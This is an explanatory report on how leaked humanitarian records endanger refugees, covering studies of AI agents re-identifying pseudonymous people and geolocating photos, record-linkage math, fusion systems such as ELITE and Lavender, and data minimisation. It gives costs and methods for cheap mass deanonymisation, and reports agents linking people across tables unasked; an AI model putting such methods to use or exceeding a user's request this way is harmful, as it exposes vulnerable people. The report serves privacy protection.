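Suppose a persecutor used a leaked register to find 100 people, and each case independently had a 1% chance of coming to light with proof of how he had found the victim. The chance that no cases came to light would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the persecutor had found 100 people this way or none should still put the probability of harm at 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or about 27%, after hearing of no cases. If each case had a 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that none did would fall to about 0.6%, and the absence of known cases would be good evidence of safety.

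In a war or under a hostile government, the chance is probably nearer the lower figure. Victims usually see only the soldiers who come for them. The Afghan commander knew why his captors had scanned him because they told him, and he could tell Human Rights Watch about it because the search had failed. If it had succeeded, they would probably have killed him, and his family might never have learned about the scanner. Interviews with survivors therefore tend to miss the successful matches. The organisations that could fill the gap have said little. The Taliban did not reply to Human Rights Watch's questions, and the only company that replied asked it not to publish the response. Even in peacetime, historians took about six decades to prove that the US Census Bureau had handed over names in 1943.

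Frightened people can also make the opposite mistake and blame a database for what an informer did. After a breach, an agency could reduce both errors by stating what it has checked, such as whether the data are for sale online or whether callers have used details found only in the register. Researchers could also compare what happened to people in a leaked file with what happened to similar people who were not in it. This would be very difficult in Gaza, because almost everyone there seems to have registered.

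## What AI agents change in re-identification

The intruders who broke into WFP's app in Gaza obtained names and phone numbers, so they did not need to re-identify anyone. Survey files, interview transcripts and location records often contain no names, and the work needed to find the people in them is part of their protection. An investigator has to read each record, think of places to look and rule out the wrong candidates. AI agents can do all of this, and in published tests they have done it for a few dollars a person. Their success rate depends heavily on how much people have written and what others have published about them.

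### Reading, searching, comparing and checking

Suppose the interviewer in Dorra typed a note at the end of Mara Oren's survey: "taught at the school by the mill until it burned; brother drove the district ambulance." An official in Veldia can match her age, district and children to the civil registry, but the registry has no column to match against the note. He could telephone someone in Tesk to ask about it, but he could hardly do that for 2,000 respondents. A language model can split every such note into separate facts and search for them in staff lists, local news or social media.

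*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides re-identification into four stages. First, a model reads what someone has written under a pseudonym and extracts details that might identify them. Software then searches a large pool of profiles for the ones most similar in meaning. Next, a model compares these candidates with the target and chooses one or none. Finally, the searcher ranks the matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

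The researchers tested this method by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles, which give people's real names and careers, to a pool of about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because the owners of those accounts had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers before the test. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches it made were correct, the method found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method.

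That contrast somewhat exaggerates the change, because the older method had to reduce each career to 332 yes-or-no attributes. Comparing the separate stages is more informative. Similarity search alone reached a recall of 4.4% at the same precision, so most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates and check its choice, which used to require a patient person.

Agents have less of an advantage when the data are already in neat columns. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix ratings in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave each agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered. From two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the right subscriber 79.2% of the time. The classical method did so 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when it allowed for dates up to 21 days off. The 60.2% figure seems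 the fairer comparison, since the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3%, with large differences between samples. With eight ratings, GPT-5 reached 99.0% and the classical method at least 98.3%.

In that test, the agents mainly reduced the need for expertise. They worked from a plain description of the task, whereas the classical method needed someone to design a similarity score and choose its tolerances. An intelligence service already employs people who can do this, but a militia may not.

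### Finding a name on the open web

In the matching tests, the right person was always in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which an agent had to search the web instead of a pool. They gave it summaries of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers, and asked it to name them. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

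All 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn profile from their account, and the researchers acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The agent identified only nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit. Without the direct identifiers, many of their comments were general remarks about software work that thousands of people could have written.

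*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) compared 15 combinations of models and settings on the same material. The researchers chose 822 people who had answered public questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person. The researchers removed names and kept the original Reddit discussions out of the search results. The five best configurations identified the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. An agent could offer several names for one interview and succeeded if any was right, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 67% on Hacker News.

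Four of the models ran with and without web search, and search improved precision and recall for all four. Without it, three of them still identified the interviewee in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using what they had learned in training. With search, the main difficulty was getting the right name into the results. When the name appeared there, the agents identified the person 91% of the time, but even the most successful configuration retrieved it for only 53% of the interviews. Longer runs were not reliably more accurate. The five best configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview, with almost the same accuracy.

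Two of those five, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use and close the account of a customer who is working through a list of refugees. It cannot do this when an army runs a copy in its own data centre. The agents in this test still depended on a commercial search service, which might notice the queries.

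Tests on real interviews have found a smaller share of people. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews in which scientists appeared to discuss published work and linked six of them (25%) to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. When Wen and Li later searched all 1,250 interviews, 43 matches (3.4%) passed repeated checks, but they had no list of true names to confirm them. Much of the gap between the two rates arises because most of the 1,250 interviewees had not described a paper that anyone could look up.

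### Links that nobody asked for

An agent may also identify someone while doing ordinary analysis. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables with exactly one person in common and asked agents questions that required both tables. In one example, a user asks whether customers who write product reviews spend more money, but does not ask who the reviewers are. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 16 of 20 cases for two of the three kinds of data and in 14 of 20 for the third. GPT-5 did so in zero to five of 20 cases, depending on the kind of data.

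Each table had only ten rows, and the researchers had planted rare values shared by the person who appeared in both tables, so the rate would probably be lower in a file of 2,000 households. Matching rows was arguably a sensible way to do some of the tasks. But GPT-5 made far fewer links than Claude 4.5 and still completed 87% of the tasks on average, compared with 97% for Claude 4.5, so identifying someone was usually unnecessary. Links became rare when the researchers instructed the agents to protect privacy.

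A similar accident could happen in an aid agency. Suppose a nutritionist in Dorra wants to know whether children who miss meals also miss vaccinations. She gives an agent the anonymous household survey and the clinic's named patient list. The agent answers her question and adds that household 212 appears to be the Orens. She did not want to know this, but the name is now in her chat history and perhaps in a draft report. Anyone who obtains either can read the family's survey answers, including their plan to go home in the spring.

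### What a search costs

The closest published test to a leaked file of aid recipients' movements is a Swiss study, *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026). The researchers recruited 43 volunteers and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. AI agents estimated each person's two addresses, consulted a public register of buildings, looked for residents in directories, and tried to confirm each candidate from other public sources. They stopped when the evidence was weak. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. The researchers' own manual searches suggested that only 25 of the 43 were fully identifiable, so the agents correctly named 72% of those people.

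Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without human attention. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost about $5.35, compared with $1.50 to $6 on Hacker News. In 2007, a researcher named Krumm used location traces and an online telephone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers.

A search for all 2,000 people in a survey of Halm, the fictional camp of 40,000, would cost about $4,500 at the Swiss price. It would take six days with four searches running at a time, as the Swiss team ran them. A human analyst who needed three hours per person would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The three hours are a guess because neither team timed human investigators on the same task, though Lermen and colleagues also think manual searches could take hours.

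When each search took an investigator half a day, people with no political importance had some protection because nobody would bother to look for them. At $2.24 a search, someone can look for every respondent in a file and decide afterwards which of them matter.

### When most people cannot be found

An agent's list of names can be unreliable even if each search is cheap. Everyone in the Hacker News test had a public profile for the agent to find, but far fewer people in a refugee camp would have one. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 survey respondents have left enough public traces to be identified. If the agent finds 67% of those, it produces 67 right names. On Hacker News, it gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%. At the same rate across all 1,000 respondents, it would also produce 74 wrong names, so more than half of its list would be wrong.

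| People who can be found, out of 1,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 | 74 | 90% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 48% |
| 10 | about 7 | 74 | 8% |

The searches would cost $1,000 to $4,000 in every row. If 100 people were findable, each correct name would cost $15 to $60, and the searcher would still have to work out which 67 of the 141 names were correct.

These figures assume that the agent finds respondents with public traces as easily as it found Hacker News users, and that it makes wrong guesses equally often about people with no traces. The second assumption is weaker, because an agent that finds nothing about a farmer from Tesk might give up, or it might keep looking until it found someone who roughly fitted. In the Swiss test, Thees and colleagues could not identify 16 of their volunteers even by hand, and the agents gave a wrong name for one of those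 16, or 6%. That is close to 7.4%, but one error is too few to settle the rate.

A searcher can also accept only the matches the agent rates most highly. In Wen and Li's test, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% for six configurations. Everyone in that test had a web page, so precision would be lower in a population where few people do.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this adjustment:

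precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who can be found, and R is the recall among them. M is the rate at which people who can be found are given a wrong name, and F is the same rate for people who cannot be found. In the example, π is 0.1, R is 0.67, and M and F are both 0.074, which gives a precision of 0.067/0.141, or 48%. To restore 90% precision without losing recall, the searcher would have to cut wrong guesses to a tenth of their Hacker News rate.

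The researchers applied the formula to a test in which they split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves and tried to match the halves. They estimated that their method would find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. If that is right, rare targets are much less safe than the table suggests.

However, the estimate extrapolates far beyond the test data. To reach 90% precision at that base rate, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million of the users who had no match. The test included 5,000 such users, so the estimate must be based on a strict threshold at which none of them was wrongly matched. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, a test of this size would still show no errors 37% of the time, and precision would be about 4%. The result is good evidence that a strict threshold removes most wrong names,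 but not that the method would work when only one user in 10,000 has a match.

A persecutor might use a list even if more than half of it is wrong, since soldiers can visit 141 addresses and question whoever they find. That would also endanger the 74 people the agent wrongly named.

### Locating photographs

Photographs can reveal where they were taken even without recorded coordinates. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on archived street scenes in which an agent could turn, zoom and move along the road. Some of the scenes came from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two expert players in each round averaged about 70 kilometres. The experts had a map but only one minute, while the agents had no map and up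 to 40 steps.

A location estimate that is off by 207 kilometres may identify a country or region, but not a camp. The scenes also leave out much of Africa and Russia and almost all of mainland China, where street imagery is scarce. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) reports that four older models named the right city for 37.4% of images from African countries and 56.5% of those from a group of mostly Western countries. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

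The people in a photograph can also mislead a model that guesses where it was taken. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) used image-editing software to insert people of different apparent origins into 329 photographs with known locations. When a person's appearance did not match the place, continent-level accuracy fell by 16% to 47%, and some guesses moved towards the region the researchers associated with that person. A searcher looking for a refugee who has resettled far from home might therefore get the wrong continent. This would protect the Orens less, because they fled to a neighbouring country whose residents may look much like them.

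The test closest to humanitarian photographs used pictures of floods, storms and fires that volunteers had located for emergency managers. In *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a system to match each picture to street-level and satellite images of possible locations. Its first choice was right for 40.9% of the pictures, and the right place was among its first ten choices for 69%. A shortlist of ten is more dangerous than an estimate 207 kilometres off, because someone can check ten places. But all the pictures came from the United States and its territories, where reference images are plentiful. None of these tests used photographs of refugee camps, where rows of similar shelters might make matching fail or a distinctive water tower might make it easy.

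### Would this work on displaced people?

No published study seems to have tested re-identification on humanitarian records. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tests whether models can sort interviews by theme, not whether they can name the speaker. One interview in it shows how revealing such text can be, because the speaker gives a home district, describes the family's land and crops, and mentions positions that relatives held. The text-based re-identification tests above used English-language websites and interviews, so they are weak evidence for interviews in Arabic, Tigrinya or Rohingya.

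Most refugees also have less about them online than the people in these tests. Wen and Li found that the agents' average recall, counting only confident answers, was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together usually identify one person, whereas an actor shares each film with a large cast. A farmer from Tesk who shares a phone with her sister would probably be harder to find than the actors.

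Re-identification seems to depend more on the amount of matching material about a person than on the number of candidates. Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in one Reddit film community to their comments in others. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In the LinkedIn test, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts lowered recall only from 68.3% to 55.2%. A refugee who appears in one short survey may therefore be fairly safe from a web search, even in a small camp, but one who has given long interviews to three organisations may be at risk.

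The results probably apply best to aid workers and to exiled journalists and activists, because many have professional profiles and their employers or publishers name them online. To protect a woman it quotes, an agency might call her "a midwife who moved from the capital to run the clinic in Dorra" instead of naming her, but an agent could identify her from a staff page and an old conference programme.

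An adversary with a civil registry does not need to search the web. The agents in the interview test failed mainly when the right name never appeared in their search results. Veldia's registry contains nearly everyone from Tesk, so an official there starts with a list that includes the right name. The base rate is also higher, since almost every respondent from Veldia has an entry to find.

The official may not need an AI agent either. If the survey and the registry both record age, district and children accurately, an ordinary matching program should do almost as well as an agent, as it did with eight Netflix ratings. An agent would help more when ages are wrong or village names are misspelled. It could also use Mara's note about the school if the official had a second source, such as the education ministry's payroll. None of these studies measured how many more people an agent would find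 this way. Militias without a registry could use an agent to investigate people cheaply, but it would have to rely on the web, where many villagers hardly appear.

Results from early 2026 probably understate how well agents can now identify findable people. Ko and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and Lermen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check matches in their LinkedIn test, but developers have since released much stronger models. Wen and Li compared models on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the interviewee. GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the interviewees, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Some of that difference may reflect GPT-4.1 mini's smaller size. A stronger model still cannot find a name that is in neither its training data nor any source it can search, so better models increase the risk to the midwife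 more than to the farmer.

Agencies could measure the risk to refugees without exposing anyone by testing on invented data. They could create a fictional population with a civil registry, add realistic spelling mistakes and wrong ages, and write survey notes in the interviewers' languages. Researchers could then have an agent and an ordinary matching program try to name the survey respondents, and count how many names each gets right and wrong. Some respondents should be missing from the registry so that researchers can measure how often an agent gives a wrong name when there is no correct match, which they could not learn from the Hacker News test.

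## How fused records become lists and maps of people

An agent that identifies one survey respondent produces a single lead. A government that wants to arrest thousands of people also has to decide whom to look for first and where, and the information it needs is usually scattered across several files. Fusion systems join these files into one profile per person and sort the profiles for whoever will act on them. Aid agencies also use these systems, and most of the method is older than AI.

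### From a register to a map

Suppose Veldia has a list of 3,000 people it wants to arrest, including Mara Oren, and has obtained a register of 500,000 refugees in Sarn. Technicians first ingest both files, loading them and converting them to a common format so that "Lwr Tesk" and "Lower Tesk" are recorded as the same village. Software then links records that seem to describe the same person. It scores each linked profile, for example by how likely the person is to still live at the recorded address. It then ranks the profiles by score and displays the highest-ranked ones as a list or as dots on a map.

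Much of the uncertainty in the records disappears before they reach the map. The clerk in Dorra knew which ages she had guessed, and the technician knew which village names he could hardly read, but the officer who opens the map sees only a dot, with no indication of those doubts.

### How software decides that two records match

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two Canadian government statisticians, published the theory behind much of today's record linkage. For each field, such as surname, the software needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. If the field agrees, the pair earns a match weight of

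log2(m/u).

For surnames, m might be 0.95, because clerks misspell some names, and u might be 0.01. If the surnames agree, the weight is log2(m/u), or 6.6 bits. Each bit doubles the odds that the records match, so this weight multiplies the odds by 95. If the surnames differ, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), or −4.3 bits, which divides the odds by about 20.

| Field (invented rates) | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it differs |
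|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Given name | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| Home village | 0.85 | 0.002 | +8.7 | −2.7 |
| Year of birth | 0.80 | 0.02 | +5.3 | −2.3 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |

If all five fields agree, the weights add up to 29.1 bits. Veldia needs almost 19 of those bits just to reach even odds, because a pair picked at random has only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being a true match. Comparing 3,000 wanted people with 500,000 records makes 1.5 billion pairs, and at most 3,000 of them are true matches. The remaining 10.2 bits give odds of about 1,150 to 1 that the record is Mara's.

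If the clerk wrote down the wrong year of birth, the total falls to 21.5 bits, and the probability that the record is Mara's falls to 85%.

Even 85% may be much too high, because adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, and in a village they seldom are. If one person in five from Lower Tesk has the surname Oren, a shared surname adds only about 2.2 bits once the village has already matched. The true probability is then 23%, but software that uses the national rate for surnames will still show 85%. This error is especially likely to affect a minority whose members come from a few villages and share a few surnames.

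A false link also mixes up two people's histories. If the software joins Mara's file to that of another woman with the same name, the second woman's profile will list Mara's relatives as her own, and an officer reading it will have no obvious reason to doubt the connection.

### What a small error rate does to a long list

Suppose Veldia sets its threshold so that the software finds 90% of the 3,000 wanted people and wrongly matches 0.2% of everyone else. The software then lists 2,700 wanted people and 994 of the other 497,000 refugees, so 27% of the names on the list are wrong. A salesman could truthfully call the software 99.7% accurate, because it sorts all but 1,294 of the 500,000 people correctly.

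| People sought | False-match rate | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 2,700 | 99 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 2,700 | 994 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 2,700 | 4,970 | 35% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 270 | 999 | 21% |

Out-of-date addresses make the result worse. If 80% of the addresses for correctly matched people are current, soldiers who visit the addresses of all 3,694 people on the list will find 2,160 of the people they want. The other 1,534 visits, or 42%, will lead them to a stranger or an empty shelter.

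Where to set the threshold depends on who bears the consequences of each kind of mistake. A police force that has to answer to courts has some reason to avoid false matches, but an army clearing a minority's villages may have none.

### ELITE

The best-documented system of this kind is ELITE, which Palantir developed for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media revealed it in *'ELITE'* in January 2026, using internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. ELITE receives addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), among other sources. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), private data brokers and the open internet also supply data.

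ELITE shows people whom ICE might deport as points on a map. Selecting a point opens a dossier with the person's name, date of birth, photograph and Alien Registration Number, which US authorities use to identify noncitizens. A score from 0 to 100 shows how likely the person is to be at the address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that officers can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to see everyone inside it, and filter the results by criteria such as criminal history.

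A weak score matters less when officers choose areas rather than single addresses. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes testimony, reported by 404 Media, in which an ICE official said officers would skip a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood and go to a denser area instead. A denser area gives them a better chance of finding someone. Suppose a block has ten addresses, each with a score of 30%. If the scores are accurate and independent, the chance of finding at least one of the ten people is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. Officers can expect an arrest even though most of the addresses are wrong, and the neighbours bear the consequences of the errors.

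A score of 80 should mean that about 80 of every 100 people with that score are at the address, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on how accurate ELITE's scores are or how its human review works. They also could not determine whether ICE bought ELITE separately or as part of a larger Palantir contract.

Many people can search ELITE. Five ICE officials said in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) that it comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer from ICE's recent hiring surge said new recruits could open it before passing full background checks. Neither Palantir nor DHS, ICE's parent department, responded to Loftus.

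### What language models add

Most of this can be done without a language model. Computers could link records and draw maps long before 2020, and the Census Bureau mapped Japanese Americans by block in 1942 without a computer. Language models mainly help by reading material that older software could not. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) classes ELITE as generative AI and describes the problem it is meant to solve as hard-to-read addresses in documents such as criminal records and warrants. Officers found it slow to extract these addresses themselves.

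The equivalent in an aid agency's files would be case notes and survey comments like the one about Mara's brother. Match weights cannot use this text because it has no separate fields to compare. A model could also summarise a long dossier or let an officer ask for people in plain words instead of setting filters.

Using a model to compare every pair is too expensive. At a hundredth of a cent per comparison, 1.5 billion pairs would cost $150,000. A sensible system would use match weights to shortlist pairs and the model only for doubtful ones, much as Lermen and colleagues used similarity search before using a model to choose.

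Models also introduce their own errors. A model reading a warrant might mistake the victim's address for the suspect's. With match weights, an auditor can see that a wrong birth year lowered the match score of Mara's record by 2.3 bits, and can correct the weight if needed. A model can persuasively explain why two records match, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Even a model that reads records well still has to find a few thousand people among half a million.

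### The legal objections to ELITE

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires specific facts about a person or place before a judge can issue a search warrant. Biometric Update argues that an address score alone would not meet that standard. But ICE makes most civil immigration arrests using administrative warrants, which don't come from a court, and its officers wait for people on pavements, in car parks and in courtyards. No judge reviews the score in these cases.

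This puts bystanders at risk. In January 2026 Kristi Noem, then the head of DHS, said that officers on a targeted operation might ask people nearby to prove their identity. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that officers need reasonable suspicion about the particular person, and that standing near an operation does not provide it. In a related ruling the following month, a federal judge in Oregon ordered immigration agents in the state to stop arresting people without warrants unless they were likely to escape, as Michigan Public's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) reports. The order restricts arrests regardless of what software agents use to decide where to go.

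Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues raise a second objection under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. When US agencies match records in a programme the act covers, they need a formal agreement and must let people check the information before acting against them. No such agreement for ELITE is public, and nobody seems to have notified the people on the map. It is unclear whether ELITE legally counts as a matching programme. The act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would do more for a citizen flagged by mistake than for most of the people ICE is looking for.

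According to FedScoop, DHS decided that ELITE is not "high-impact" AI because it produces only "normalized address data". US government rules require extra safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS gave 46 of its AI uses the same status, presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

This may be a fair description of the language model, which extracts addresses, but not of the whole system if officers use the map to choose a neighbourhood, as the ICE official testified. The map determines whom officers meet, even though, as DHS could reply, an officer still has to identify someone before making an arrest. A review that covers only the AI component would miss the map's effect.

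### The Medicaid dispute

Much of the argument over ELITE concerns Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Health agencies' address records are useful to immigration officers because patients keep their details current so that letters and insurance cards reach them. The same is true of aid registers, because people can miss out on food if their address or phone number is out of date.

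For years, CMS, the agency that runs Medicaid, did not share patients' data for immigration enforcement, and ICE had a policy of not using them. CMS began sharing them in June 2025. A formal agreement in July gave ICE access to the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. A group of states that eventually numbered 22 sued. Their Medicaid officials described immigrants leaving the programme and avoiding emergency care out of fear.

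Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in August 2025 because the agencies had not properly explained why they abandoned their old policies. After the agencies published new policies and reasons, he accepted the core of the government's case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), issued on 29 December. Under federal law, agencies' information on the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to DHS on request. He found the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but good enough to justify sharing basic details.

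For the 22 states, the order lets CMS share data with ICE only about people who are not lawfully living in the United States. CMS may share their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, but no health records. If it cannot separate these details from data on citizens or permanent residents, it must not share them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a DHS official called the ruling "a victory for the rule of law and American taxpayers".

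Separating people who are in the country unlawfully from others in the Medicaid data proved difficult. According to *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026), KFF, a health policy research organisation, had warned that researchers' versions of the data do not allow anyone to isolate this group. On 7 January 2026 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. Another dataset it sent that month covered refugees in Minnesota, where Operation PARRIS was beginning, and included US citizens. No public evidence shows that agents used this dataset to find the refugees they arrested.

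In March the states asked the judge to enforce his order. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for enforcement until the judge clarified the limits. In late May the judge temporarily halted the sharing as well. CMS then sent the January file to ICE a second time by mistake.

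ICE said it deleted the second copy without using it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the original. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE had also sent the January data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. The government said it had deleted the data from the chat, but Palantir did not immediately answer when asked whether it had deleted its copy. An ICE official conceded that it was technically difficult to promise the agency had found every version of the file.

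These accounts do not establish that ELITE contains Medicaid data, although several commentators have written as if they did. 404 Media traced some of ELITE's addresses to HHS, which runs many programmes besides Medicaid. Government lawyers told the states in February and March that ICE had not put the data it had requested from CMS into any system that officers use. The states quote those assurances in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (State of California et al., 2026) and point out that ICE's offer to delete data did not cover anything it received before the December order. Medicaid records from 2025 could therefore be in ELITE, and the government could settle the question by listing the system's sources.

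On 3 September 2026 Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have Medicaid data on people with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's). He told the two sides to agree on protections for others in the country lawfully but temporarily, such as people with Temporary Protected Status. It is unclear whether they have. ICE could avoid part of the problem by sending CMS the names of people with final deportation orders and receiving addresses only for them, which would keep other patients' records at CMS.

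### Lavender and the food sites in Gaza

Scoring errors have much worse consequences when a military uses the scores to choose targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Southey's summary of the reports in *The Cost of Aid*, Lavender had flagged 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The reports also described a companion system, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked people through their phones so that the military could strike them at home. The officers said an internal check had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

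The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that cross-references sources is still a fusion system, so the two accounts agree that the software combined data. They differ on whether it rated people and how carefully anyone checked the results. Outsiders cannot resolve either point without seeing the system or its records.

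Nobody has publicly shown that data collected to deliver aid have entered Lavender or any other military targeting system. Southey, who strongly criticizes how aid sites in Gaza collected data, also treats this as a possibility and considers what would follow if it happened.

The closest allegations concern the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), an American organisation that distributed food in Gaza in 2025 outside the UN system. In *US contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (Associated Press, 2025), a security contractor said some cameras at GHF sites had facial recognition software. He said staff photographed people who looked "out of place" and added the pictures to the system, and that American staff shared information on anyone "suspicious" with the Israeli military. He and a second contractor described a control room where American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched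 the footage together.

Safe Reach Solutions, the company that ran the sites, said it had never used biometrics and denied gathering intelligence. It acknowledged coordinating movements with the Israeli authorities, which it said every aid group in Gaza must do. The Associated Press could not verify the account of the contractor, who did not know where the facial recognition system's data came from or what anyone did with the results.

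Other evidence makes the denial about intelligence harder to accept than the denial about biometrics. The Associated Press saw an internal company report about a card with photographs, taken by staff at the sites, of "persons of interest". Staff could make and use such a card without facial recognition. Before the sites opened, *Revealed* (Blau and Czerny, 2025) reported that the company was urgently hiring former intelligence personnel to analyse images from cameras, drones and satellites. Blau and Czerny also obtained internal communications about identifying Hamas operatives and other armed people. The company responded that it was not assisting the Israeli military with anything. Looking for armed people may be a reasonable precaution at a crowded food site, but it produces files that an army would want.

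In August 2025, GHF also began a trial that let people reserve food online by giving personal information and photo identification. Southey objects that this was hardly voluntary for hungry people, because those who refused might miss out on a package. There is no public evidence that the military received the reservation data.

If an army obtained an aid register that people update whenever they move, it could use the register to choose which neighbourhoods to monitor with a tracking system. To find out whether this has happened, investigators would need contracts, access logs or a list of the targeting system's sources, none of which is public.

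### The same methods for delivering food

DOTS, the WFP platform that Palantir supports, is also a fusion system. It lets a planner see, for example, that flour is running out in one district while a warehouse in the next is full. The steps are much the same as in the Veldian example: load the files, match the places and items, rank the shortages and put them on a map. But the planner is looking for a warehouse and a truck, not a person, and a wrong match may send flour to the wrong town.

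WFP announced a five-year, US$45 million partnership with Palantir in February 2019. More than 60 privacy and human rights groups and individuals objected in an open letter. They were concerned about Palantir's work for intelligence and immigration agencies, and about what the company might infer from WFP's data even without names. They also wanted WFP to publish the terms of the agreement. WFP answered that Palantir would have no access to personal data about the people it helps and could not use WFP's data for its own commercial purposes.

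The two sides were partly talking about different risks. WFP's promise, if it holds, keeps Mara's name away from Palantir's staff. It does not cover figures for small areas that can identify a group. It also does little for trust, since people who see Palantir linked to ICE raids may hesitate to register for food from an agency that uses the same company. There is no public evidence that Palantir has passed WFP data to ICE or to any army. Supplying software to both WFP and ICE does not give either customer access to the other's records.

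WFP's promise may also be harder to keep than it was in 2019, because its newer assurance standards bring records of sacks and people closer together. The breach of its Gaza app in May 2026 gives WFP good reason to let an independent auditor publish which fields DOTS holds, how small an area its tables cover and whether any Palantir engineer can read them.

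## Protecting the data at collection, storage and release

A fusion system can combine only records that someone has collected, stored and released, and aid agencies can protect the data at each of these stages. Acting early is usually safer, because data that was never collected, such as a fingerprint, can't be stolen. But each protection also has drawbacks, often for the people who use the data to deliver food.

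### Collecting less, deleting sooner

The clerk in Dorra took ten fingerprints, two iris images and a photograph from Mara Oren. In *Biometrics*, a chapter of the Red Cross's handbook on data protection, Marelli (2024) suggests that one fingerprint may be enough to identify someone and prevent duplicate claims, and that taking several prints plus an iris scan may be disproportionate. He also wants agencies to delete the raw scan once software has reduced it to a template, the string of numbers used for matching, because biometric data can reveal a person's health or ethnicity.

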